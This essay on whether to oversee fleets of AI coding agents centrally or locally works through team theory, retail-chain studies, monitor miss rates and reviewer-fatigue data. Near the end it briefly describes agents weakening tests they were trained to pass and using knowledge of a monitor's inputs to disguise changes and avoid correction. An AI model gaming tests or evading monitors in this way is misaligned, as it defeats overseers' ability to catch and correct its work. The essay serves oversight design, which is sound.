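# Central or local oversight of many AI agents: what team theory, retail chains and deployed fleets show about unequal skill and delayed information

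## The choice between central and local oversight

Central and local oversight are two ways of checking the work of many AI agents that run at the same time. Take a company with 300 coding agents in ten departments. Some agents are far more reliable than others because the departments give them different instructions and tools, and code of very different quality. The company could set up one monitoring office that reads the records of all 300 agents and judges them by one standard, or it could put a supervisor in each department to watch the 30 agents there. The office would work through the records in batches, so it would often learn of a mistake a day late. A department supervisor could catch the same mistake within minutes, but some supervisors would be better at this than others.

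This company is invented, but real ones are close to it. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs planned to run hundreds of copies of the coding agent Devin, and perhaps thousands later, alongside its nearly 12,000 software engineers. Some teams had gone further by late 2026. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Brian Yang of OpenAI described building ChatGPT's advertising product with coding agents and no human-written code, and spoke of engineers as managers of agents.

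The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent as pursuing a goal with the help of tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface. A coding agent, for example, can read and change files and run commands. A *fleet* is a set of AI agents that one organisation runs at the same time, and an *overseer* is a person or AI system that checks agents' work and can correct or stop it. Under *central oversight*, one overseer, or one office applying one standard, decides for the whole fleet. Under *delegated* or local oversight, each agent or small group has its own overseer, who may act without asking the centre.

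The two arrangements differ in who holds the *decision rights*, meaning the authority to make a given decision without asking anyone. The unit that gathers information need not be the unit that decides, a point that *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) traces through decades of organisation theory. In the example, the office may have the authority to stop the payments agents, while the payments supervisor knows when to stop them.

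Neither central nor local oversight lets people read everything. One person can follow one agent closely but not hundreds, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight at this scale as a matter of choosing which agents deserve scrutiny. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the question of how many agents one expert can reliably oversee but does not answer it.

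### What an overseer can do

An overseer can approve an action beforehand, stop the agent while it works, or correct the result afterwards. These powers differ in what the overseer sees and how much harm a delay does.

Requiring approval before an agent acts prevents damage if the overseer is paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single step but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People evidently read plans more carefully. But plans leave out details, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the exact command the agent later runs.

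Stopping an agent during the work requires speed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop provides no real control if that person intervenes after the change that matters. Pausing the agent also delays the work. To limit the delay, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the disputed action and letting the others continue.

Correcting work after it is finished gives the overseer the fullest view of it. This suits unreleased code but does little for a deleted database with no backup, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back an agent's irreversible actions may be impossible.

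In practice overseers mix these powers and often start earlier. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before giving an agent any task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The sample is small and consists of heavy users, so it shows what forms oversight takes but is weak evidence of how common each one is.

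The effect of a day's delay depends on what the monitoring office has the power to do. If it corrects finished work, the correction comes a day late, and other agents may have built on the mistake by then. If it must stop bad actions, it will miss most of them. If agents must wait for its approval, they stand idle.

### Four quantities

The choice depends on how much the agents and overseers differ in skill, how late the centre learns of events, how fast conditions change, and how much one agent's work affects another's.

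The more local supervisors differ in skill, the more a single standard could gain. If the payments supervisor catches most bad changes and another department's supervisor catches hardly any, a central office would remove that difference, but it would also miss the same kinds of bad changes in every department. Leaving delay aside, centralizing improves oversight roughly when the office is more skilled than the average of the ten supervisors it replaces.

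*Delay* (d) is the number of periods between an event and the moment an overseer can act on it. How much a delay matters depends on *persistence* (ρ), the correlation between local conditions in one period and the next. Day-old information about a code base is nearly current if the code changes once a month, but it may be useless during a release, when dozens of agents change the same files every hour.

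*A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows how delay and persistence combine in an example with two sensors. The sensors report independent signals, each with variance σ², and the task is to estimate the current average of the two. Someone with one fresh reading knows nothing about the other signal, so their mean squared error is σ²/4. Someone with both readings, each d days late, has an error of (σ²/2)(1 − ρ²ᵈ), where ρ is the signals' persistence from day to day. The single fresh reading is therefore better once ρ²ᵈ falls below one half, which happens after about 3.3 days if ρ is 0.9 and after half a day if ρ is 0.5. This crossing point is a simple case of a *break-even delay*, the delay at which central and delegated oversight do equally well.

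*Interaction* (q) is how much one member's best action depends on what another member does. For example, an agent in payments might change how a shared piece of code rounds currency while agents in the mobile-app department are building features that rely on the old rounding. Each change may look fine to the local supervisor, and only someone who sees both departments will notice the clash. In a model where agents share a resource, Moeller and Krishnamachari find that stronger coupling makes it worth accepting a longer delay to get a view of the whole system. That view is worth much less when departments share nothing.

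Their result doesn't account for unequal skill, because it assumes that every decision-maker makes the best possible use of the available information. This omission matters a lot to anyone choosing between a central office and ten local supervisors, some of whom are better than others.

### Headquarters, store managers and stores

Retail chains faced the same choice long before AI agents existed, and economists have studied it quantitatively. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (Aguirregabiria and Guiton, 2023) examines a government-owned liquor chain in Ontario, where store managers of unequal skill order stock using current information, while headquarters works with sales figures that are a week old.

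| Retail chain | AI fleet | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Central overseer, for instance an office that runs a monitor (an AI system that reads agents' records and flags suspect behaviour) | Sees every site, later; applies one standard |
| Store manager | Local overseer in one department | Sees one site, at once; applies a personal standard |
| Store | Agent | The place where the work happens and mistakes show |

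The match is inexact in several ways. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that theories of supervision were developed around other subjects, such as industrial machines or human subordinates whose understanding a manager can check in conversation, and apply only imperfectly to AI agents.

When a retail chain's headquarters takes over a store's bottle orders, its number replaces the manager's. An AI overseer usually lets the agent decide, then allows or blocks the decision. The agent therefore still uses fresh local information under central oversight, which should make delay less harmful than in a shop. But while delay makes a store's order gradually less accurate, it can suddenly remove almost all the value of a check on an irreversible action, if the check comes even a second after the action.

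The choice also depends on whether the centre gives advice or issues vetoes. Moeller and Krishnamachari's model implies that old information about the whole fleet cannot hurt a well-informed local overseer who is free to ignore it. But a veto is binding, so one based on outdated records can block work that is now sound.

Software can also put a copy of the central standard at every site, which a retail chain cannot easily do. The automated check that Anthropic built into Claude Code evaluates each command before it runs, so one standard applies everywhere with hardly any delay. But the check can lack local knowledge. After an outside firm, Apollo Research, attacked it with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more information about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

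### Unequal agents and unequal overseers

In the liquor chain, "unequal skill" refers only to differences among managers. In a fleet of AI agents, it can refer to differences among the agents or among the people and systems that check them, and these two problems have different remedies.

If the agents are unequal but the overseers are equally good, there are no differences in judgement for central oversight to remove. Giving the weaker agents more scrutiny does help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that overseers relax approval requirements for agents that have shown themselves reliable. A central office is well placed to compare 300 agents on one scale, but it can publish the ranking and leave the decisions to the departments. If the overseers are unequal, the same agent's work will pass in one department and fail in another,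 and a single standard addresses that problem directly.

Rejection records alone may not show whether an agent is weak or its reviewers are rejecting sound work. The bank BNY has nearly 140 "digital employees", each made of several agents and each with a supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews output, according to Microsoft, which supplies the bank with AI tools. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) had earlier reported that they have human managers and performance reviews. At one point reviewers were sending back some of the payments agent's responses that were not wrong, because they had kept habits from the way people used to do the work. On a dashboard of rejection rates, the agent would have looked weak. A company can check for this by giving the same piece of work to several reviewers, or by moving reviewers between agents and seeing whether the rejections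 follow the reviewers.

Overseers differ in how they work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupted the agent more often. An individual overseer may also get worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, gather evidence that long use of automated systems weakens the attention and expertise that oversight needs.

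Supervisors may tire within a single session. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, which probably made them less careful than a supervisor with something to lose. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the test cannot measure how much skill varies between people, which matters most here.

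### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory shows which quantities matter and whether each favors central or local oversight, but calculating the break-even delay requires numbers that theory cannot supply. Its assumptions may also fail for a given fleet. Moeller and Krishnamachari assume that today's actions do not change tomorrow's conditions, but one coding agent's change becomes part of the code that the next agent has to work with.

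Field data cover years of decisions by people with real money at stake, but usually under only one of the arrangements being compared. Headquarters in Ontario never took over the ordering, so Aguirregabiria and Guiton had to simulate centralised ordering with a model fitted to the managers' past orders. They also could not tell from the orders alone whether a manager with unusual habits was biased or knew something that headquarters did not. They treat the unexplained part of those habits as bias, which gives an upper bound on the gain from centralising, whereas treating it as knowledge would give a lower bound.

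In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) drew on team theory, the economics of decision-makers who share one goal but know different things. They kept each problem and its decisive facts fixed and varied only who received the facts. Across eight language models, success fell by 22.9 percentage points when several agents each held part of the information rather than one model holding all of it. It fell by a further 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in long documents. The cause of these drops is clear, but their size may differ in an ordinary company, because every fact in the test problems was necessary and none went out of date while the agents conferred.

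Records of deployed fleets show what goes wrong at full scale, including failures that nobody thought to test for, but they are weak evidence about causes. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, and only flagged sessions were counted, so part of the gap may come from different people doing different work. A company with ten departments could get better evidence about causes in its own fleet by randomly choosing which departments answer to the central office and which to a local supervisor.

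## Theory: Marschak and Radner's team, with members of unequal skill

Team theory began as an attempt to treat organisation as a mathematical problem about who should know what and who should decide what. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak 1955) drew on the economics of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the theory of communication. Jacob Marschak started with a particularly simple case, an organisation whose members all want the same result. Roy Radner and Marschak developed the subject in a 1955 discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*, which a statistics journal published in 1962. Their book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, followed in 1972.

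Before Marschak and Radner, economists had mostly studied planners who exchange messages until they reach the ideal allocation, as if messages cost next to nothing. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, explains that Marschak introduced teams to account explicitly for the cost of information. Team theory studies how well a team's members can do with a fixed amount of communication through fixed channels.

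### The model

Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, give the general form of a team problem. The state x covers everything relevant that no member controls, such as which of today's code changes are faulty. Each member i sees only a signal about the state, yᵢ = ηᵢ(x). The functions η₁ to ηₙ form the *information structure*, which specifies who knows what when each decision is made. A decision rule αᵢ assigns an action aᵢ to every signal that member i might receive. The payoff ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ) depends on the state and on everyone's actions, and all members want to maximise its expected value. They agree on how probable each state is, and they choose all the decision rules in advance.

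*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005) compares a team to one rational person with imperfect recall, who makes each decision sensibly but forgets the information they had for the previous one.

When a team has the best possible set of rules, no member can raise the expected payoff by changing only their own rule. Marschak and Radner call this *person-by-person optimality*. Some worse sets of rules also have this property. Suppose the supervisors of two departments each choose between an old and a new convention for rounding currency. The company earns 1 if both use the old convention, 2 if both use the new one and nothing if they differ. When both use the old one, neither supervisor can raise earnings by switching alone, but the company earns half of what it could.

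Radner found conditions that exclude such traps. If the payoff is concave and differentiable in the actions, any person-by-person optimal plan is also optimal for the team. Concave means a compromise between two plans never has a lower payoff than the average of their payoffs, which is clearly false of the rounding conventions. Differentiable means the payoff has no kinks. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) adds that Radner's theorem also needed a technical condition, local finiteness, which fails in some applications, and that Krainak and co-authors later relaxed it.

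Arrow's own example violates the requirement about kinks. Several managers each hold one resource and know only their own supply. A joint product needs one unit of every resource, so the smallest contribution sets the output. Whatever a manager holds back earns a smaller sum elsewhere. If the others contribute nothing, one manager's contribution produces nothing. It is therefore person-by-person optimal for everyone to contribute nothing, even though the team would do better if everyone contributed.

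Where the conditions hold, a designer can find the best rules by asking what each member should do given the others' rules. This greatly simplifies the task, because team problems are hard to solve in general. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports that some set of linear rules is optimal when uncertainty is normally distributed and the payoff is quadratic. It also reports that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time.

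Linear rules can fail even with a quadratic payoff if one member's action changes what another member later sees. Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* discusses the standard case, which Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968. In that case, an action also serves as a message, and the best way to send it may be nonlinear. Coding agents create this situation whenever one edits a file that another department's supervisor will inspect. The example below leaves out this effect.

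### Two supervisors and one testing system

Suppose the payments and mobile-app departments run their coding agents on one shared testing system. Each morning each supervisor decides how many agents to run above or below the usual number. Call these departures a₁ and a₂. Let μ₁ and μ₂ measure how much more or less work than usual is worth doing in each department that day. They are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The company's payoff is

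2μ₁a₁ + 2μ₂a₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂.

The first two terms reward a supervisor for running more agents when there is more work, and the squared terms penalise running too many. The last term is the interaction between the departments. When q is positive, extra agents in one slow down the other's tests. For q between −1 and 1 the payoff is concave and smooth, so person-by-person optimality is enough to make the supervisors' rules optimal for the team.

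With local knowledge, the payments supervisor knows only μ₁ and does best by choosing a₁ = μ₁ − q·E(a₂), where E(a₂) is the other department's expected action. Since μ₁ gives no information about μ₂, E(a₂) is the average action, zero. Each supervisor therefore ignores the other and sets aᵢ = μᵢ, and the team earns 2σ² on average.

A centre that knows both conditions solves a₁ + q·a₂ = μ₁ and a₂ + q·a₁ = μ₂ together. It chooses a₁ = (μ₁ − qμ₂)/(1 − q²), with a matching formula for a₂, and the team earns 2σ²/(1 − q²). At q = 0 this equals the payoff under local knowledge, because each supervisor already knows all that matters to their own decision. At q = 0.5 central knowledge raises the payoff by a third.

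An example shows where the extra third comes from. Let each μ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that σ² = 1, and keep q at 0.5. When both departments are busy, the local supervisors each choose 1, which crowds the testing system, and the team earns 1. The centre would hold each department to ⅔ and earn 1.33. When only the payments department is busy, the supervisors choose 1 and −1 and earn 3. The centre would move more capacity across, choosing 2 and −2, and earn 4. The average is 2 with local supervisors and 2.67 with the centre.

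The gain depends on the square of the interaction, so it is very small when the interaction is weak, at 1% for q = 0.1 and 4% for q = 0.2. At q = 0.9, central knowledge multiplies the payoff by more than five. These figures assume the centre learns both conditions without delay.

### Reporting only exceptions

Marschak and Radner compare information structures the same way in any team. They fix who knows what, find the best rules for that structure, compute the expected payoff and subtract what the information costs. Before costs, more accurate information can never lower the expected payoff. But Garicano and Prat point out that team theory supplies only the benefits of information. The costs have to come from observing real organisations. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, study the value of price and demand messages when the team must decide before the exchange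 finishes.

Management by exception, one of the structures in the 1972 book, resembles the way many companies would like to run a fleet. Members act alone in normal conditions, but if any of them sees something abnormal, they all meet and pool what they know. Each meeting has a fixed cost, and the team decides in advance which signals count as abnormal.

In the testing example, let q be 0.5 and let each μ be ±1 on 90% of days and ±5 on the other 10%. Meeting every day would raise the average payoff by 2.27, before subtracting the cost of the meetings. If the supervisors meet only when at least one department has an extreme day (μ = ±5), they meet on 19% of days and gain 1.73, about three quarters as much. Meeting only on those days is better than meeting daily or never if each meeting costs between about 0.7 and 9. Extreme days account for most of the gain because the value of coordination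 grows with the square of the conditions.

The weak point is that a supervisor may not recognise an exception. A supervisor who mistakes a 5 for a 1 calls no meeting, and nobody else knows that the team needed one. Exception reporting can also help when judgement higher up is poor. In a model by Moritz Mosenhauer, a manager overreacts to unusual events, and management by exception may benefit the firm by controlling the information the manager gets.

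A centre can also set a limit and leave the decisions inside it to the members. In Arrow's resource problem, the best rule is for all managers to contribute their whole supply up to a common ceiling, which the centre can compute from probabilities alone. Suppose there are two managers, supplies are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit held back earns a quarter of what a unit of the joint product earns. The best ceiling is then 0.5. Compared with making no joint product, this ceiling achieves five eighths of the gain that complete information would allow. Managers could also send rough reports to the centre, which would send back an updated ceiling. A company could similarly set a spending limit for agents that the central office revises each week, while department supervisors decide individual cases.

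Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, examine a related division of labour for a team with many processes. In one arrangement they compare, a resource manager with full information divides the resources, and each process manager then makes a local decision from local information. Central control of the shared resource can therefore coexist with local control of the work. The interaction term may explain this split, because one department's choice affects another's through the shared resource.

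### Members who make mistakes

Everyone in the model so far makes the best possible use of what they know, but real managers don't. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* describes an experiment in which sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation. Few made any mathematical calculations, and only ten percent recommended the solution that is optimal under team theory. Designing an information system is harder than ordering stock or reviewing a code change, so the figure probably overstates how badly people do at routine decisions. But Aguirregabiria and Guiton found large differences among the Ontario store managers.

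*Skill* can enter the model as how close a decision-maker comes to the best decision its information allows, measured by the variance of its errors. Suppose supervisor i chooses μᵢ + eᵢ instead of μᵢ, where the error eᵢ has mean zero and variance τᵢ² and is unrelated to the day's conditions. If the two supervisors' errors are independent, they lower the team's expected payoff by τ₁² + τ₂². The interaction doesn't affect this loss, because one supervisor's excess is as likely to coincide with a shortfall in the other department as with an excess.

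A central overseer is likely to repeat a mistake in both departments, and a shared error of variance τ² causes a loss of 2(1 + q)τ². Each department's own wrong decision accounts for τ² of this loss, and the remaining 2qτ² arises because the two mistakes are always in the same direction. If the office overestimates how much work is worth doing, both departments run too many agents on the same day and slow each other's tests. At q = 0.5, a shared error causes a 50% larger loss than two independent errors of the same size.

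The centre therefore gains from coordination and loses from shared errors, and both effects grow with q. It does better than two local supervisors when its error variance τc² satisfies

2(1 + q)τc² < τ₁² + τ₂² + 2σ²q²/(1 − q²).

Suppose the local supervisors' error variances average 0.3σ². With no interaction (q = 0), central oversight does better only if the centre's error variance is below that average. At q = 0.5, the centre's error variance can be as high as 0.42σ² and central oversight still does better. At q = 0.1, however, the limit is 0.28σ², which is stricter than with no interaction, because the loss from shared errors grows in proportion to q while the gain from coordination grows with q².

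This effect becomes severe with more departments. If ten departments interact in pairs, with q = 0.1 for each pair, perfect central knowledge would raise the payoff by only 5%, from 10σ² to 10.5σ². A shared error lowers the payoff by 19τ², while ten independent errors of the same size lower it by 10τ². To match ten supervisors whose error variances average 0.3σ², the central office needs an error variance below about 0.19σ².

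This calculation assumes the extreme case, in which the centre's errors are identical in every department. A central office also makes some mistakes that affect only one department, and these cause no extra loss. Conversely, if all ten supervisors rely on the same AI monitor with the same instructions, their errors will be partly shared even though the company has delegated the decisions. The company would then bear the extra loss from shared errors without gaining any coordination.

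### Errors that a member knows about

The loss from an error depends on whether the person making it knows that their judgement is unreliable. Suppose the payments supervisor has only an estimate of μ₁, s = μ₁ + e, whose error e has variance τ² = 0.3σ². A supervisor who treats the estimate as exact sets a₁ = s and loses 0.30σ². This is unrecognised bias, meaning that the supervisor unknowingly acts on something irrelevant.

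A supervisor who knows how noisy the estimate is will respond to it less strongly. The best response is to multiply the estimate by σ²/(σ² + τ²), which here means acting on about 77% of it. The loss is then σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²), or 0.23σ². Knowing about the noise removes almost a quarter of the loss, even though the estimate is no more accurate.

The difference is larger for weak supervisors. When τ² = 2σ², the loss is 0.67σ² if the supervisor allows for the noise in the estimate and 2σ² if not. The second figure is twice the loss from ignoring the estimate and running the usual number of agents every day, which needs no decision-maker.

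A company can act on this without changing who makes which decisions. It can test each supervisor on cases with known answers and show them their results, so that those who overreact can correct for it. The company would have to check that they do, because the calculation assumes that they correct by exactly the right amount.

### Authority for some members only

If the company must treat every department alike, it doesn't matter how the unrecognised errors are distributed. Two supervisors with error variances of 0.3σ² each cost the team 0.6σ², and so do two with 0.1σ² and 0.5σ². Only the average counts. (With noise that the supervisors allow for, the unequal pair does slightly better, losing 0.42σ² in total against 0.46σ², because the noisier supervisor holds back more.)

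The spread matters a lot once the company can choose who decides in each department. The payoffs below are in units of σ² and assume that the centre's error variance is also 0.3σ². In the last column, the first supervisor keeps authority and the centre decides for the second department.

| Error variances of the two supervisors | q | Both local | Both central | First local, second central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
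| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.77 | 1.93 |

With no interaction, the mixed arrangement helps only because it replaces the weak supervisor and keeps the strong one. With q = 0.5, it also preserves half of the gain from coordination. The centre knows both departments' conditions and can adjust the second department to what the first is likely to do, and the first supervisor can respond more strongly to μ₁ knowing that the centre will adjust to it. The mixed arrangement also avoids a shared error because different people make the two decisions. Full central control is still slightly better at q = 0.5 when skill is equal, but the mixed arrangement is clearly better when skill is unequal.

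At q = 0, selective authority beats treating both supervisors alike only if the company can identify the stronger one more reliably than chance. If it mistakenly takes authority from the strong supervisor and leaves it with the weak one, the payoff falls to 1.20, below either uniform arrangement. Picking the supervisor at random gives 1.40 on average, the same as treating both alike.

### Diverse judgement and hard problems

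Shared errors do more harm than independent ones in the testing example because the two departments compete for capacity. The opposite is true where their work must fit together. Suppose the departments exchange data and each supervisor chooses how strictly to apply a format. If both make the same mistake, it may do little harm, but a mismatch breaks the connection. This case corresponds to a negative q in the model. At q = −0.5, a shared error of variance τ² causes an expected loss of τ², half the loss from two independent errors of the same variance.

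Andrea Prat's *Should a Team Be Homogeneous?* (2002) proves a general version of this, which Garicano and Prat summarise. A firm can hire two types of worker who are equally able and equally paid but see the world differently. If the workers' actions are complements, so that more of one raises the value of more of the other, the best team contains only one type. If the actions are substitutes, a mixed team is best, provided the two single-type teams would perform equally well. Jacques Crémer had concluded in 1993 that shared knowledge is worth having when coordination matters, but that when coordination matters little, members with different information can respond more strongly to what each of them sees.

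Prat's theorem can help a company decide whether to install the same monitor in every department. It implies that the same monitor is better for work that has to be compatible, and that different monitors are better for agents that compete for the same resources. But the theorem compares only equally able workers, so a company choosing between one excellent monitor and several mediocre ones needs to know the error variances as well as q.

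Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) considers what happens when knowledge is expensive to acquire. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists who know the rarer ones. This reduces training costs, but specialists have to spend time on each question that reaches them. The firm should train workers less and have them ask specialists more when communication becomes easier, and have workers handle more problems themselves when learning becomes easier.

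The specialists' time is a constraint for the company in the example. If ten department supervisors each review 40 cases a day and pass on 10% of them, and each of those takes the central office 15 minutes, the office has ten hours of work a day, too much for one person. If better supervisors pass on only 5%, it has five hours. Whether the central office can keep up therefore depends partly on how skilled the local supervisors are.

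In Garicano's model, workers know when they have failed to solve a problem. A supervisor who confidently approves a faulty change doesn't know it is faulty, and so never passes it on. Sending hard cases upward therefore helps with gaps in knowledge that people recognise, but not with unrecognised bias. To catch such errors, a central office would have to review a random sample of the cases that supervisors approved without asking.

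Garicano and Prat also review two results on how many local overseers to have and which agents to put under each. In a model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom (1991), managers have limited time and an able manager learns more from each hour. The best number of managers first rises and then falls as ability increases, because weak managers aren't worth their wages and a few very good ones can make nearly all the available savings. Crémer (1980) finds that a firm should group its units into divisions so that transfers between divisions are as predictable as possible. By this rule, agents whose exchanges are hard to predict belong under the same overseer, even if they are in different departments.

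### Members with goals of their own

Every result in the testing example assumes that the members want the same thing. Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, compares such members to "well-programmed robots" who follow the designer's rules without needing incentives. He meant the comparison for people, but it suits some AI overseers quite well, because a company writes the instructions for its own automated monitor and the monitor has no budget or career to protect. The assumption is also reasonable for human supervisors who share an employer and are not judged mainly by how much their own department ships. It is much less reasonable if a supervisor's bonus depends on fast releases.

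A difference in goals does not always matter. In the testing example, a supervisor who cares only about their own department still chooses a₁ = μ₁ when acting on local knowledge, because the other department's departure from normal averages zero. Problems arise when the centre depends on supervisors to report μ₁ and μ₂. If their reports capture only a share r of the variation in local conditions, the team earns at most 2rσ²/(1 − q²), so the centre matches error-free local supervisors only if r is at least 1 − q². At q = 0.5 the reports must capture 75% of the variation, and with no interaction they must capture all of it.

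Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) explains how much supervisors would choose to reveal. In its model, a firm has two divisions whose decisions must suit local conditions and also fit together. Each manager knows their own division's conditions, gives extra weight to its profit and can say anything without penalty. Headquarters can decide after hearing both managers, or the managers can talk to each other and then decide for themselves. The firm cannot tie pay to what the managers say and can only choose who makes the decisions.

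They find that a greater need for coordination makes managers more informative to each other but less informative to headquarters. A manager exaggerates to headquarters because headquarters will pull the division's decision towards the other division's, and the harder it pulls, the more the manager gains by exaggerating. Local control can therefore be better even when coordination is very important, as long as the managers are not too biased. In the team model, stronger interaction always makes central knowledge more valuable, but this conclusion can reverse when the centre has to get that knowledge from people with their own interests.

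How far this applies to AI agents depends on what the centre reads. Exaggeration is a risk when a monitor reads an agent's own summary of its work, as it is when headquarters listens to a division manager. It is not the main problem when the monitor reads the commands the agent ran and the files it changed, because the monitor then doesn't rely on anyone's account. The company can lower the risk by giving more weight to records the agent cannot edit.

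Economists usually respond to conflicting goals by changing rewards. Theodore Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, observed that employees far down a hierarchy may pursue objectives quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders cannot monitor them, and looked for ways to induce them to act as a team. Radner (1989), in *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory*, gives an example of the loss that conflicting goals can cause. Two partners share their output equally, but each bears the full cost of their own effort, which rises with the square of that effort. Each partner then puts in half the efficient effort, and together they get three quarters of the net benefit possible.

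If the partners work together repeatedly, care enough about the future and can see each other's effort, they can sustain the efficient level of effort by threatening to cut back. But Radner shows that if each sees only the joint result, which also depends on luck, some loss may remain however patient they are. Agents can do better when a supervisor rewards each for its own results. This is a reason for a fleet to record which agent made which change, since a shared record of failures does not show which agent to correct.

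Rewards are less dependable when the team member is an AI agent. A developer can reinforce good results in training, but an agent trained to pass tests may learn to weaken the tests, and its operators cannot inspect its goals the way they can read an employment contract. The rule that more information never hurts a team also fails if the agent's aims differ from the company's, because knowing which records the monitor reads may help the agent avoid correction.

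Variance is then a poor measure of an overseer's skill, because the errors are now related to the conditions. An overseer can be right about nearly every ordinary change and still miss those an agent has disguised. A disguise that gets past a single central standard would work in all ten departments, whereas an agent facing ten different local standards would have to find a separate weakness in each.

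## Theory: what late information costs the centre

In the example of the shared testing system, the centre beat the local supervisors because it knew both departments' conditions that same morning. If its records instead arrive a few days late, the centre must work out how many agents each department should run today from what the departments needed a few days ago, while each supervisor can see what their own department needs now.

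### The example over time

Let each department's condition μ follow a first-order autoregression, which means that today's value is a fraction of yesterday's plus a random shock:

μₜ = ρμₜ₋₁ + wₜ

The shocks have mean zero and variance (1 − ρ²)σ², which keeps the variance of μ at σ² however long the process runs. The supervisors decide every morning, so one period is one day. If ρ is 0.9 and payments has enough extra work for ten more agents today, the best forecast is enough for nine tomorrow and about eight the day after.

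A centre that sees conditions d days late should therefore forecast today's conditions by multiplying what it sees by ρᵈ. This forecast has variance ρ²ᵈσ², so ρ²ᵈ is the share of the variation in local conditions that the centre can predict. At ρ = 0.9 the share is 81% after one day, 53% after three days and 23% after a week. At ρ = 0.99 it is still 87% after a week.

Because the payoff is quadratic, the centre does best by putting its forecasts into the same formulas it would use for the true conditions. It then earns

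ρ²ᵈ · 2σ²/(1 − q²).

Delay reduces everything the centre earns, including what it earns by matching each department's agents to its work. At q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, a centre that is three days late earns 1.42σ², less than the 2σ² that error-free local supervisors earn without coordinating.

### The break-even delay

Real supervisors make errors. If the average variance of those errors is τ², the two supervisors together earn 2σ² − 2τ². An otherwise error-free centre does better only if

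ρ²ᵈ/(1 − q²) > 1 − τ²/σ².

Solving for d gives the break-even delay:

d* = ln[(1 − q²)(1 − τ²/σ²)] / (2 ln ρ)

The factor 1 − q² represents the value of coordination, and it shrinks as the departments affect each other more. The factor 1 − τ²/σ² is the share of the ideal payoff that the supervisors keep despite their errors. Dividing by 2 ln ρ converts these advantages of the centre into days, because ln ρ measures how quickly its records lose value.

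Local supervisors' errors and interaction each lengthen the centre's break-even delay, and their effects add because the logarithm of a product is a sum. With τ² = 0.3σ² and ρ = 0.9, the supervisors' errors add 1.7 days and an interaction of q = 0.5 adds 1.4, so the break-even delay is 3.1 days. The table gives the break-even delay in days for other cases.

| Persistence (ρ) | q = 0, τ² = 0.1σ² | q = 0, τ² = 0.3σ² | q = 0.5, τ² = 0.1σ² | q = 0.5, τ² = 0.3σ² |
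|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 5.2 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 32.1 |

The break-even delay depends most on persistence. Raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about ten times longer, while tripling the supervisors' error variance at q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 adds little more than a day. A company deciding whether it can tolerate a slow central office should therefore measure how fast its departments' conditions change before measuring how good its supervisors are.

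It can do this without assuming an autoregression, using only the correlation r between conditions today and d days ago, because r² replaces ρ²ᵈ. With τ² = 0.3σ², the centre does better if r is above 0.84 at q = 0, or above 0.72 at q = 0.5. This version also covers departments with a weekly rhythm, where last Tuesday's record may predict this Tuesday better than Saturday's does.

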